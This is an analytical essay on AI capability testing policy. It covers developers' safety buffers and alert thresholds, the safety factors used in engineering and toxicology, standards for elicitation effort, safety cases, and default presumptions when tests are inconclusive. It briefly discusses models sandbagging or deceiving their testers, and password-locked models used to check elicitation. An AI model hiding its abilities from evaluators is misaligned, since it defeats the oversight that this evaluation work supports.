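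Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as extra computing. For example, a model trained with twice the compute, using methods twice as efficient, has four times the effective compute. Anthropic also promised to test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It designed the tests to trigger early and aimed for a buffer of 6x, larger than the 4x testing interval, so that training could continue while the tests ran.

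Anthropic's sixfold buffer was mainly meant to keep it from overshooting a threshold between tests, and that purpose could use up most of the buffer. Suppose a model scores just under the trigger, so Anthropic continues training and tests again after a fourfold increase in effective compute. The model then needs only 1.5 times more effective compute (6 ÷ 4) to reach the threshold. That remainder has to cover any training during the tests, plus any ability the tests missed. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed in 2023 were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute.

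Anthropic wrote that nobody could "truly upper-bound" what a generative model can do, and suggested that more dangerous levels might need a larger buffer to allow for new elicitation techniques. If it learned that its tests had understated the capabilities of a model already on sale, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that the buffer would usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary.

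A year later, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the 6x buffer, because its techniques "aren’t capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need numerical predictions later.

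The review also found that one round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. The delay gave staff time to improve their elicitation, so Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That is a reasonable trade, since testing every three months isn't very useful if the elicitation is poor. But the change also doubled the time in which a new technique could go unnoticed, just when Anthropic had admitted that it couldn't say how large its buffer was.

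By 2025 Anthropic had dropped the sixfold figure. It now had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", meaning techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or much custom infrastructure. The policy still included headroom in case someone stole the model or fine-tuned it in the months after testing, but Anthropic called those effects very difficult to estimate and made only informal forecasts of them. If a model came out just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this scheme with a rewritten policy centered on published risk reports.

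### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind (2024) planned from the start to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model became dangerous. In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google calls the dangerous levels Critical Capability Levels and sets an alert threshold "marginally earlier" than each one. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported in September that this was still the newest version.

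The alert thresholds are meant to allow for a model reaching a critical level before Google next assesses it. Like most of Anthropic's 6x, they cover progress between tests. When a model reaches one, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. (Version 3.1 also introduced lower "tracked" levels, but those mark a smaller danger of their own, significant rather than severe harm, and aren't a margin for the larger one.)

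Google also says its tests have to be conservative because other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google does when testing it. It makes an exception for AI research ability, because it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than Google to draw that out. For that ability, Google may also look at how much its models are speeding up its own work.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro all reached the alert level for hacking, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it too, with stronger hacking skills than its predecessor, according to the model card that ConductAtlas quotes. Google concluded each time that the model was below the critical level, and it kept adding safeguards. The alert was therefore useful, but now that four models have reached it, it no longer shows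 how close a model is to the critical level. On Google's main hacking benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the older set and none of the 13 in the newer set from start to finish. The older set therefore has almost no room left to show further gains, and the newer set has yet to show any.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and at first Google couldn't rule out that the model had reached the critical level as well. After further analysis, Google concluded that it hadn't. Google then revised its framework to look more directly at expected harm in the real world, and under the revised version the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert. Yet Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Deep Think on a benchmark about planning DNA cloning, and about as well on one about troubleshooting virology experiments.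 Google may well be right that the old alert was badly calibrated, and it kept its safeguards in place anyway. Still, an outsider can't easily tell whether the new margin is better calibrated or just smaller.

When Google decides whether a model has reached a critical level, it also includes a separate "safety margin" for the limits of its tests and threat models. The report describes this margin but doesn't give its size. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks developers for a safety margin. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework's new version, welcomes the lower tier and the stronger security standard but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

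### How engineers and toxicologists chose their margins

Structural engineers had to choose margins long before they could calculate the chance of a collapse. A factor of safety is the load that would break a structure divided by the load it is supposed to carry, so a beam that fails at 20 tonnes and carries 10 has a factor of 2. Engineers based the early factors on experience and judgment, and tended to raise them as they learned how much loads and materials vary but could not measure the variation well.

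By the 1920s some engineers were proposing to base designs on the statistics of loads and strengths instead. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* gives the full argument. Strength and load both vary, so the factor of safety varies too, and a single value for it can't describe the risk. Suppose two kinds of beam both have a factor of 2, with an average strength of 20 tonnes and an average load of 10. The load on each has a standard deviation of 2 tonnes. If the strength also has a standard deviation of 2 tonnes, about 1 beam in 5,000 fails. If the strength has a standard deviation of 5 tonnes, about 1 in 32 does.

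Engineers kept safety factors but split them. European building codes usually multiply the weight of the structure itself by 1.35 and the weight of people and furniture by 1.5, because designers can predict the structure's weight more accurately. Other factors cover the materials. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) describes everyday practice as a simplified form of probabilistic calculation, which engineers still back up with robust design and quality assurance.

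Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic design and safety factors are complementary. Probabilities are useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of a safety measure. But most applications involve too much uncertainty to calculate an objective chance of failure, and safety factors are indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. This use of safety factors is the best precedent for a capability margin, since the elicitation gap is such a danger.

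Toxicologists use round numbers in a similar way. To set a safe daily dose of a chemical, they start with the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals, say 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. They divide by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others, which gives a safe dose of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. Toxicologists at the U.S. Food and Drug Administration proposed the combined factor of 100 in the 1950s, and nobody had derived it from a measured distribution.

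Later work made parts of it measurable. Regulators divided the first 10 into a factor of 4 for how the body absorbs and clears a chemical and a factor of 2.5 for how its tissues react. If experiments show that people clear a certain chemical half as fast as the animals did, they can replace the 4 with a 2, and the combined factor drops to 2 × 2.5 × 10, or 50. Factors have also gone up. Since 1996, U.S. law has required an extra tenfold margin for infants and children in limits on pesticide residues, unless reliable data support a different one.

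Both professions started with a guess, split it into parts with known causes, and replaced some of the parts as measurements came in. An AI developer could do the same, with separate allowances for larger token budgets, better scaffolds, fine-tuning and methods that don't exist yet. Developers can estimate most of these by experiment. The allowance for future methods is the hardest to estimate, and it has no real counterpart in toxicology, because new research doesn't make people more sensitive to a pesticide.

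Engineers and toxicologists also see some of their errors, as when a bridge collapses. If a capability margin is too small, the developer may not find out until somebody uses an ability the tests missed.

Clausen and Cantwell (2007) argue in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* that safety factor rules are methods for making decisions and don't define what makes a decision right. People use them to draw conclusions from incomplete data when they need a simple method and can't or won't wait. A developer whose model scores 34 on a capability test with a limit of 35 has followed the rule, but the model may still be dangerous.

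### Two improvements at once

A safety margin that covers any single improvement can be too small for two combined. As an illustration, suppose a model needs exactly 6 times as much effective compute to reach the threshold, which puts it at the edge of a 6x buffer. If each doubling of compute adds 4 points, its score of 39.7 is about 10.3 points below the threshold. After the test, somebody builds a better scaffold that helps the model as much as 5 times the compute would, and somebody else finds a cheap fine-tuning recipe worth 3x. Either gain alone is smaller than the buffer, but together they are worth 15x if they multiply.

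| What people have added | Total gain | Score | Compared with the 6x buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1x | 39.7 | untouched |
| Better scaffold | 5x | 48.9 | 1.2x left |
| Better scaffold and fine-tuning | 15x | 55.3 | exceeded by 2.5x |

The gains multiply only if the two improvements help in different ways. If the scaffold and the fine-tuning fix the same weakness, fine-tuning might add only 1.1x, for a total of 5.5x, and the buffer would hold. The buffer fails if fine-tuning adds more than 1.2x. Testers have to try the techniques together to find out, because separate measurements of 5x and 3x are consistent with either result.

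A bigger buffer doesn't help for long, because three independent 5x improvements multiply to 125x and nobody knows how many improvements the next year will bring. Retesting helps more. If the scaffold appears in March and the fine-tuning recipe in September, a June test gives a score of 48.9, and the developer has until September to add safeguards. If both appear between two tests, the developer gets no warning. For a model whose weights are public, even the June test would come too late.

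### Objections to margins

Evidence from past models doesn't settle how large a margin should be, because a developer that wants 5 points and a regulator that wants 30 can each cite real cases. A defender of margins could point out that toxicologists had no better basis for their safety factor of 100 when they adopted it, and it still gave them a number to correct. But toxicologists could correct it by studying the same chemical again, whereas a new AI model may differ from the ones already tested.

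Margins also lack a common unit. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for full testing after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. It used calendar time for those improvements because it had no metric for them, so nobody could add the two and compare the total with a buffer. Converting everything into equivalent training compute, as Davidson and colleagues did, would give a common unit, but the amount of compute a technique is worth varies enormously from test to test.

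Another problem is that abilities can jump. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and the model completes each one 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, it finishes the whole attack about 11% of the time. If its success rate on each step rises to 95%, it finishes about 60% of the time. A margin on the whole-attack score might be far too small for that jump, while a margin on the single-step score would only have to cover a rise from 80% to 95%. This is a good argument for easier warning tests, although they don't catch every kind of jump. A margin based on AISI's early hacking results would have been much too small once larger token budgets began to help.

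The objection that worries me least on paper and most in practice concerns pressure.

A margin only matters when a model falls inside it, and by then the developer has a finished model to sell. The developer investigates and usually concludes that the model is below the threshold, which looks like evidence that the margin was too wide. Evidence that it was too narrow appears only if someone retests an old model and finds more capability. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to write new tests if the old ones proved overly conservative. Google may update an alert threshold if a model is still far from the critical level, and can also tighten its alerts when progress speeds up. Each of these powers is sensible, but because the developer learns automatically about false alarms and not about missed dangers, a margin is more likely to shrink than to grow over time.

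The best argument for margins is that they handle ordinary gaps with little effort. In Starace's tests, a 10-point margin would cover the difference that scaffolds made to GPT-5.5, but not the difference they made to Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks. A margin also gives the developer time to build safeguards before they are needed, if the developer tests often enough and keeps control of the weights.

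Developers can also correct a margin each time someone finds that a test understated a model. If a new technique raises the score of last year's model from 40 to 52, the rule can require a margin of at least 12 points on that kind of test from then on. This counters the pressure to shrink the margin, but only if someone keeps retesting old models. The correction also comes too late for the first model whose gap exceeds the margin, because developers have already released it without enough safeguards.

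### Evidence that would support a margin

A developer that proposes a compute buffer should first show how scores on the test rise with compute, using several models of different sizes. Without that curve, a 6x buffer could correspond to 8 points or 10, and the conclusion of the running example depends on which it is. The developer should also measure how much the main elicitation techniques add on that test, separately and in combination, and how quickly new ones have appeared. It then has to test often enough that the gains in a typical interval fit inside the margin, with time left to install safeguards.

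A developer can test a safety margin by taking models it would have cleared two years ago, applying today's best techniques, and counting how many reach the threshold. If none of 20 do, and they are a fair sample, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still about 14%. Getting it below 5% takes 59 separate models with no failures. The developer has to choose the margin before running this check, because anyone can find a margin that would have worked on models they have already examined.

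Even a good result covers only the techniques invented in those two years. If the next two bring larger gains, as happened with token budgets for hacking, the margin will fail despite its record. A margin based on this evidence would still be much better than a number picked to let the current model through. An outside auditor could tell which kind a developer was using if the developer published the size of the margin, the data behind it and the date of every change.

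## How much elicitation effort should a developer have to show?

Suppose two developers each report a score of 40 against a threshold of 50, one after an afternoon of testing and the other after eight weeks. A safety margin gives both scores the same result, because it depends only on the distance to the threshold. Under an effort standard, a score below the threshold counts only if the developer can show that its testers tried hard enough, so the eight-week score may count but the afternoon score won't.

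The developer can show which methods its testers used, how long they worked, and what each method added to the score, even though it can't show that the elicitation gap is below 10 points, at least against a strong attacker. If it has no record of this work, the regulator treats the test as though nobody had run it.

### What the record contains

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed standard for such a record, covering tests of chemical and biological abilities. It was written with advice from 23 experts and includes sample wording from an imaginary developer. The standard covers only the reporting, so a company could fully meet it with an honest account of a poor test.

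The record starts with which version of the model was tested. Testers often work on an early snapshot, and if it differs from the model the company releases, McCaslin and colleagues want an estimate of how far their abilities differ. They also want to know which safeguards were on. A model that refuses half the questions scores low, but the refusals no longer limit it once somebody finds a way around them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body of AI developers, therefore recommends keeping "low-refusal" versions for testing only. But removing refusals can damage a model. In two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without, so a careful developer tests both and uses the higher score.

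For tests of whether models can act on their own, METR (2024) requires tools and scaffolding that at least let the model reason step by step, run commands and see the output, and keep track of a task too long to fit in its context window. Testers should also fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools. If a new model is noticeably worse at these basics than the previous generation, the test set-up is probably at fault.

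A report that mentions "custom fine-tuning" could mean an hour on a few dozen examples or a month on a private collection of software flaws, so the developer has to describe the data and the method. (How far fine-tuning limits what an attacker could do is a separate question, and depends on the attacker.)

A reviewer also needs the number of attempts and the limits on tokens and time, since any of these can stop a model that was about to succeed. The imaginary developer reports three scores on one test: 47.3% with the standard set-up, 52.6% with more scaffolding, and 63.7% with more scaffolding, a larger budget and the best of five attempts. An alert reviewer would ask for a fourth result, because the score rose 16 points in two steps and shows no sign of levelling off.

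Staff hours show how much work went into all this. In the same example, six researchers worked full time for eight weeks, outside specialists spent 120 hours on adversarial prompts, and the company's red team spent 240 hours looking for ways around the safeguards. Hours are a poor measure of skill, but they do show when a developer has made very little effort.

The last part is a log of what the testers tried. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written by government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, advises testers to record every change, the reason for it and its effect. It also advises them to tune their methods on one set of tasks, typically 70–80% of the total, and report results only on the rest. Testers who skip this step usually inflate the score, which is the safer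 mistake when the ability is dangerous. But they may also fit their prompts so closely to a few tasks that the model does worse on the others. AISI has its researchers report failed methods as well as successful ones to avoid duplicated effort, but a regulator could use the same entries to see how many ideas the team had tried.

Some of these details would help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer leave them out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them.

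### Reading the failures

Much of the work in METR's guidelines is explaining why the model failed. A spurious failure has little to do with ability, as when the model does half the task and suggests that somebody else finish it. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. METR calls a failure a tradeoff if an easy fix for one task could hurt performance on others. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, and telling it to hurry would help on that task but cause mistakes elsewhere.

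Testers begin with practice tasks. They fix every spurious failure and keep working on the other failures until they have dealt with all the major types, or have dealt with the five most important and new types are emerging. Then they run the real test. If spurious failures occur there too, testers can fix the fault and rerun the task, patch it and let the model continue, or count the run as a success.

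How testers treat failed runs can decide whether a model reaches the threshold. Suppose the model solves 40 of 100 tasks. A reviewer reads the 60 failed runs and finds 4 refusals, which are spurious, so the score becomes 44. In 7 more runs, the model ran out of tokens because it checked its work too often. METR lets testers choose how to handle such tradeoffs. If they treat the 7 as spurious, the score rises to 51, which reaches the threshold. If they make a reasonable attempt to fix the behavior on the practice tasks, and the fix doesn't carry over to the real ones, the 7 remain failures and the score stays at 44. A legal standard would have to settle that choice in advance, because the developer would obviously prefer the lower score.

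METR's test counts a failure as spurious if an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task could spot and correct the mistake, and if the same mistake keeps appearing. An outside reviewer can therefore read the transcripts and check that each failed run has an explanation that fits.

At the end, METR asks the testers to declare that they know of no easy way to predictably improve the model's performance by a large amount. They don't have to promise that none exists, since another team that tried 100 strategies might find one within a week. Ideally, a second team then tries to beat the score.

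METR described these guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. METR's *autonomy evals guide* estimates that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month. It also warns that the result can understate or overstate the model's abilities, because testers may overlook a fault that is easy to fix or excuse one that reflects a real limit.

### A safety case with its weak points marked

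A record of elicitation effort supports only one step in the argument for releasing a model. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the whole argument as it applies to hacking. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable, and operators of nuclear plants and railways already write them. This one makes an inability claim, which is that the model can't add an unacceptable risk of cyberattack even with no safeguards.

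The developer starts with the easiest dangerous scenario, such as a person with little hacking experience who uses the model to attack critical infrastructure. If the model is no help there, it is unlikely to be much help with anything harder. The developer picks hacking exercises that represent the scenario, works out how an attacker one level more skilled would score on them, and shows that the model doesn't lift the inexperienced person to that level. It must also defend the claim that the tests did not under-elicit the model, because otherwise the low score can't support the rest of the argument.

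Goemans and colleagues divide under-elicitation into too little effort by the testers and sandbagging by the model. To rule out too little effort, the developer offers its elicitation records, evidence that it followed outside guidelines such as METR's, and audits of its internal quality control. It also follows public leaderboards, where people compete to get the most out of similar models, to learn which techniques others use. Fine-tuning the model on correct solutions is evidence against both problems.

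The template also lists "defeaters", which are reasons a claim may fail despite the evidence. Somebody who finds a better technique may keep it secret, so it never appears on a leaderboard. A hostile state with a private collection of software flaws may get more from fine-tuning than the developer did. The solutions used in fine-tuning may suit people better than they suit the model. And a model might evade fine-tuning if its abilities jumped suddenly, although developers can watch for such jumps by tracking how performance grows with model size.

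Goemans and colleagues don't resolve these problems. They suggest a conservative threshold to account for secret techniques and private data. That amounts to a safety margin, so the effort argument still depends on how far tests understate a model, which nobody has measured. They also assume, without offering evidence, that too little effort and sandbagging are the only sources of under-elicitation.

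The template treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities in later versions. This would show how quickly small doubts add up. If a safety case needs ten independent claims and each is 95% certain, the chance that all ten hold is about 60%.

### Assumptions that count against the developer

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, would make the developer bear the consequences of assumptions it can't defend. They want regulators to require developers to publish a list of every assumption behind a safety argument, with a justification for each, and have outside experts review it. For a model that already exists, they list three core assumptions: the developer has considered all the relevant threats, a model that fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous ones, and the elicitation was adequate. They list seven more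 for predictions about future models.

A law like this could stop development if tests revealed a danger, if the list was missing, or if the justifications were inadequate. For high-risk systems, Barnett and Thiergart want development to continue only if the assumptions hold with very high probability. Development could therefore be stopped after a score of 40 if the developer didn't justify its elicitation, just as it would be after a score of 55.

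How strict the rule is depends on what counts as a justification. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might justify its elicitation against human attackers, but they don't see how anyone could currently do so for a model acting on its own. Read that way, the rule would stop every model that might be dangerous on its own, regardless of its score or how hard its testers worked. An effort standard is easier to meet because the developer has to defend the testing but doesn't have to prove the conclusion.

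A regulator could still adopt the list without the automatic halt. The developer and its critics would then argue about a named assumption, such as whether hacking exercises resemble real attacks, rather than about whether 40 feels safe.

### When the testers may stop

Testers can always try one more prompt, so a standard has to define how much effort is enough. The guidance contains three criteria for this.

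| Yardstick | Testers may stop when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State of the art | they have used the best techniques known for this kind of task | some techniques are secret, and the best ones keep changing |
| The attacker's resources | they have done at least as much as the expected attacker could | somebody has to estimate what the attacker could do |
| Diminishing returns | more work barely raises the score | the result depends on which ideas the testers had |

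Goemans and colleagues consider state-of-the-art elicitation the most demanding standard. It normally means prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, revised over several rounds. They accept less elicitation if the threat comes from unskilled attackers, and the Frontier Model Forum likewise recommends matching the effort to what realistic adversaries would invest. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says elicitation only has to reach a level that suits the purpose of the test, which isn't always the most a model could do.

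Matching the attacker's effort saves money, but it is easy to miscount the attackers. The developer's eight staff-weeks, or 40 working days, are far more than the few free evenings one amateur may have. But if 100,000 amateurs each spend one evening on the model, they put in far more time than the developer did, and whoever finds a good trick may post it online. For a popular model, the relevant comparison is with what all the amateurs could find and share. Matching the attacker also gives no answer for a model acting on its own, because there is no human attacker to match.

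None of the three deals directly with sandbagging. According to Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does address it by requiring elicitation that minimizes the risk of a model deceiving its testers.

The yardsticks work better together. Testers can use the attacker's resources to decide which kinds of method belong in the test, public research to find the best current version of each, and diminishing returns to decide when to move on to the next.

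### What an effort curve can tell a regulator

A developer can document diminishing returns by recording the score each time its total elicitation effort doubles. Suppose the model scores 25 after one staff-week, 34 after two, 38 after four and 40 after eight. The gains are 9, 4 and 2 points, so each is about half the one before.

If the gains keep halving, the next ones are 1, 0.5 and 0.25 points, and the score never passes 42. But the same four scores also fit a curve on which every further doubling adds 2 points, so they are weaker evidence that the model is below 50 than the first curve suggests.

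| Total effort | If gains keep halving | If every doubling adds 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 8 staff-weeks (measured) | 40 | 40 |
| 16 staff-weeks | 41 | 42 |
| 64 staff-weeks | 41.8 | 46 |
| 256 staff-weeks | 41.9 | 50 |

On the second curve, the model reaches the threshold after 256 staff-weeks, about a year's work for five people. An amateur couldn't match that, but a criminal group with money might, and a state easily could.

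Measurement noise makes the forecast less reliable. If each score has a standard uncertainty of 1.5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard uncertainty of about 2.1 points, so the true value of the last gain, measured at 2 points, could easily have been 4. At 4 points per doubling, the model would reach 50 after about 45 staff-weeks. The developer can cheaply remove most of this noise by repeating each test, and a regulator should require this before accepting any curve.

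More runs won't help if somebody finds a new method. Suppose the testers' scaffold hid error messages from the model throughout the eight weeks, and another team builds one that shows them. With the new scaffold the scores are 37, 46, 50 and 52, so the model reaches the threshold after four staff-weeks. The first curve was accurate only for the old scaffold. Similarly, in Glazunov and Brand's tests of GPT-4 Turbo, better tools raised the score far more than extra attempts did.

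A curve can also flatten because a sensible team tries its best ideas first. The gains then shrink as the good ideas run out, even if the model is capable of much more. Separate curves for prompts, scaffolds, token budgets and fine-tuning would at least show which of these the team had barely explored.

The curve is more useful for rejecting a null result than for confirming one. If the scores had been 25, 34 and 43 after one, two and four staff-weeks, and the testers had stopped there, a regulator could reject the result without predicting how much further the scores would rise.

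### What companies have shown so far

Even careful companies have fallen short of these standards, as Anthropic admitted in 2024 when it found basic techniques missing from its tests. In 2025 Anthropic reported scores of 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 for the previous Sonnet model on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR had already got 0.51 from the earlier model on the same tasks. So the difference between the two teams' elicitation changed the score ten times as much as the difference between the two models did. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by giving the model several attempts. Researchers often get several attempts at a problem, so the higher figure is probably closer to the ability that matters.

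An effort standard would also require better records than companies were publishing in 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. Each report contained useful information that the others lacked, but none did well at describing the elicitation conditions in detail, which is what a regulator would need most.

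Disclosure has improved in some places. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, compared company reports in *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) and said that Anthropic's system card for a newer model covered its tools, its scaffolds and its use of versions trained not to refuse. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic with "strong elicitation" in its tests for autonomous research ability and for scheming. That judgment doesn't document hours, budgets or failed attempts, and it doesn't apply to every company or every kind of test.

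Outside checking is also difficult. In 2024 METR spent ten days with OpenAI's o1 models and still found many failures that looked fixable. Small changes to its scaffold had raised performance substantially, and METR said it could not confidently set an upper limit on the models' abilities. In 2026 the security researcher Holz complained in *Who checks what AI can do?* that the most important findings about advanced AI are also the hardest to verify, because much of the evidence stays inside the companies. Unless outsiders have access, a regulator enforcing an effort standard would have to trust the developer's own account of how hard it had tried.

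### Effort is not a limit

The simplest objection is that a developer can meet any effort standard and still be wrong about the model. The regulator wants to know what the model can do, and eight weeks of skilled testing does not establish that.

Elicitation effort removes the causes of under-elicitation that an ordinary attacker would overcome first, such as refusals, badly written prompts and small budgets. It puts no upper limit on the gap between a model's measured and actual capability, but an attacker who still gets more out of the model needs an idea or a resource that the testers lacked. There are fewer such attackers, though nobody can say how many fewer, and a regulator worried about them also needs a safety margin or safeguards.

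A second complaint is that testers would treat the standard as a checklist. A team could log every setting and keep its practice tasks separate from the test tasks, yet still use prompts that no expert would choose. AISI treats the more intuitive and creative parts of its own checklist as evolving norms, and such norms are hard to write into law. A fixed list also goes out of date, as the small token budgets of early 2025 did within a year.

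METR suggests checking an elicitation procedure by running all of it on a password-locked model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A regulator could give such a model to the developer's team without the password and see how much of the ability the team finds. If the team recovers only a third of it, the team's null results on other models deserve little trust, however much effort it has documented. Success would be weaker evidence that those results are reliable, since a planted lock may be easier to undo than a real elicitation gap.

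Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that a model's developer can't be solely responsible for assessing it, because outsiders with a better scaffold or more computing power can get more out of the model than the developer's own tests do. They argue that whoever builds the scaffold, or harness, around the model should share that responsibility, because the builder controls what the combined system does and can best foresee it.

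Riegler and colleagues' own experiment is modest evidence for this. They planted nine security flaws in a program of about 550 lines and built a system of search patterns, ready-made attack inputs and a very small language model. The full system found all nine. Without the hand-built parts, the model pointed to two of the flawed lines and could not trigger any of the flaws. But the patterns and ready-made inputs accounted for seven of the nine by themselves, and the researchers had refined the system against these same flaws. The experiment shows that a system's score can be a very poor measure of the model inside it, but not that the model had an ability its maker had missed.

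They also cite a comparison in which one model's pass rate on 89 command-line tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the harness. That is much better evidence that outsiders can exceed a developer's result. However, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found differences of at most 8 points on coding tasks. To separate the model's contribution from the harness's, testers should also run the harness with a much weaker model or no model. If the score hardly falls, the danger comes mostly from the harness, and restricting the model won't remove it.

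Riegler and colleagues concede that their argument supports restricting access too. If a company can't tell what others will get out of its model, limiting who can use it is a reasonable precaution.

They still assign the company specific duties. It should publish its results as lower bounds and state the test conditions. While it runs the model on its own servers, it should keep monitoring how people use it. If it plans to publish the weights, it should do its elicitation beforehand, because it can't control the model afterward. In the running example, the published result might read "at least 40, with eight staff-weeks of work, a command line, 10 million tokens per task, the best of five attempts, and no fine-tuning." A customer that plans to give the model 50 million tokens per task would then know that the result doesn't cover its use and that it needs its own test.

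The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating published results as valid for a limited time, because techniques often improve quickly after a release. Developers would set the expiry date based on how fast they expect techniques in that field to improve.

Riegler and colleagues also want independent testers to have the resources for elicitation that the company can't do itself. If such a team raises the score from 40 to 52, the model has reached the threshold and needs the stronger safeguards, whether or not the developer was at fault. Whether the developer broke the effort standard depends on how the team raised the score. If the team used a technique invented after the release, the developer's declaration that it knew of no easy improvement was honest. If the team only fine-tuned the model to follow instructions and use tools, the declaration was careless or false, because METR has recommended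 such fine-tuning in its guidelines since 2024.

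## What should be presumed when the tests settle nothing?

Usually no second team raises the score. The developer has tested the model for eight weeks, it still scores 40, and the regulator can't tell whether it could reach 50. A default presumption determines how to treat the model in the meantime.

Whoever writes the rule has to settle in advance what triggers the presumption, what the developer must do while it lasts, what evidence rebuts it, and when it lapses. The trigger is an observable fact, such as a score above 35 or, in European Union law, a certain amount of training compute.

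Without a trigger, a presumption that the ability is present would cover even a toy model, since nobody can prove an upper limit on its ability either. A trigger of 35 would exempt a model that scores 20 but cover the model that scores 40. The trigger is therefore a kind of safety margin, and somebody has to choose its width. Mistakes do less harm than they would under a ban, though, if a model above the trigger only needs safeguards.

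Rebutting the presumption can be easy or impossible, depending on the evidence required. If a record of eight staff-weeks of elicitation is enough, the presumption only requires developers to put in a set amount of effort. If the developer has to show that no attacker could get the model to score 10 or more points above its test result, nobody can rebut the presumption and it becomes permanent.

### A presumption in a company's policy

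Anthropic's 2025 policy had a rule of this kind. The company had to show that a new model was unlikely to reach a threshold, or else "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". This approach grew out of a change in October 2024, when Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold.

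The case had four parts. For the model that scored 40, the developer would first have to name the likely attackers and routes to harm, and argue that it had overlooked none that carried much risk. Second, it would have to explain why the model failed the tests, and check that the cause was the model and not the test. Third, its researchers would have to try, and fail, to get useful results from a version without safety training, using a realistic attacker's resources. Fourth, it would have to forecast informally how much the score might rise before the next round of testing.

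If the company couldn't make the case, it had to install the stronger safeguards and check that the model didn't need the next level up. Until the safeguards were ready, it could use stopgaps such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model for one subject. If no stopgap was good enough, it would withdraw the model or, where the concern was theft, delete the weights. It also promised not to train a model of equal or greater ability until its security met the higher standard.

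The policy set no end date for the presumption. In a footnote, Anthropic warned that there might be "a substantial period" in which a model wasn't demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still couldn't rule out the risk.

### Presuming the ability present or absent

In the running example, the loss is 5 for needless safeguards, 20 for a dangerous model released with safeguards, and 100 for a dangerous model released openly. With these losses, it is better to presume the ability is present unless its probability is below about 6%. But that calculation assumes a wrong presumption lasts for the whole period, and one kind of mistake may be much easier to correct than the other.

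Suppose the losses build up evenly over a year. If the model is harmless but the rule presumes the ability is present, the developer has a strong reason to gather evidence, and if it succeeds after three months, it has lost only 1.25. If the model is dangerous but the rule presumes the ability is absent, the developer has no reason to look further, and the full loss of 100 may follow. On these assumptions, presuming the ability is present is the better choice whenever the probability that the model has it is above about 1.5%.

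Now suppose that rebuttal is impossible, so that needless safeguards cause the full loss of 5, but that outsiders would expose a dangerous model within a month and the developer would then add safeguards. The loss from wrongly presuming the ability absent falls to about 27, compared with 20 for safeguards from the start. Presuming it absent is the better choice if the probability that the model has the ability is below about 43%.

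Presuming that a dangerous ability is absent is therefore defensible only if outsiders find such abilities quickly and report them. Bug bounties and independent testers help, but an attacker may find the ability first, and some harms happen all at once instead of building up over a year.

What a developer must do in the interim matters as much as whether the ability is presumed present or absent. If the model is harmless, forbidding its release causes a loss of 15, three times the loss from needless safeguards. Since a developer can't safeguard weights once they are published, presuming the ability present amounts to a ban on publishing them.

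### How much evidence should displace a default?

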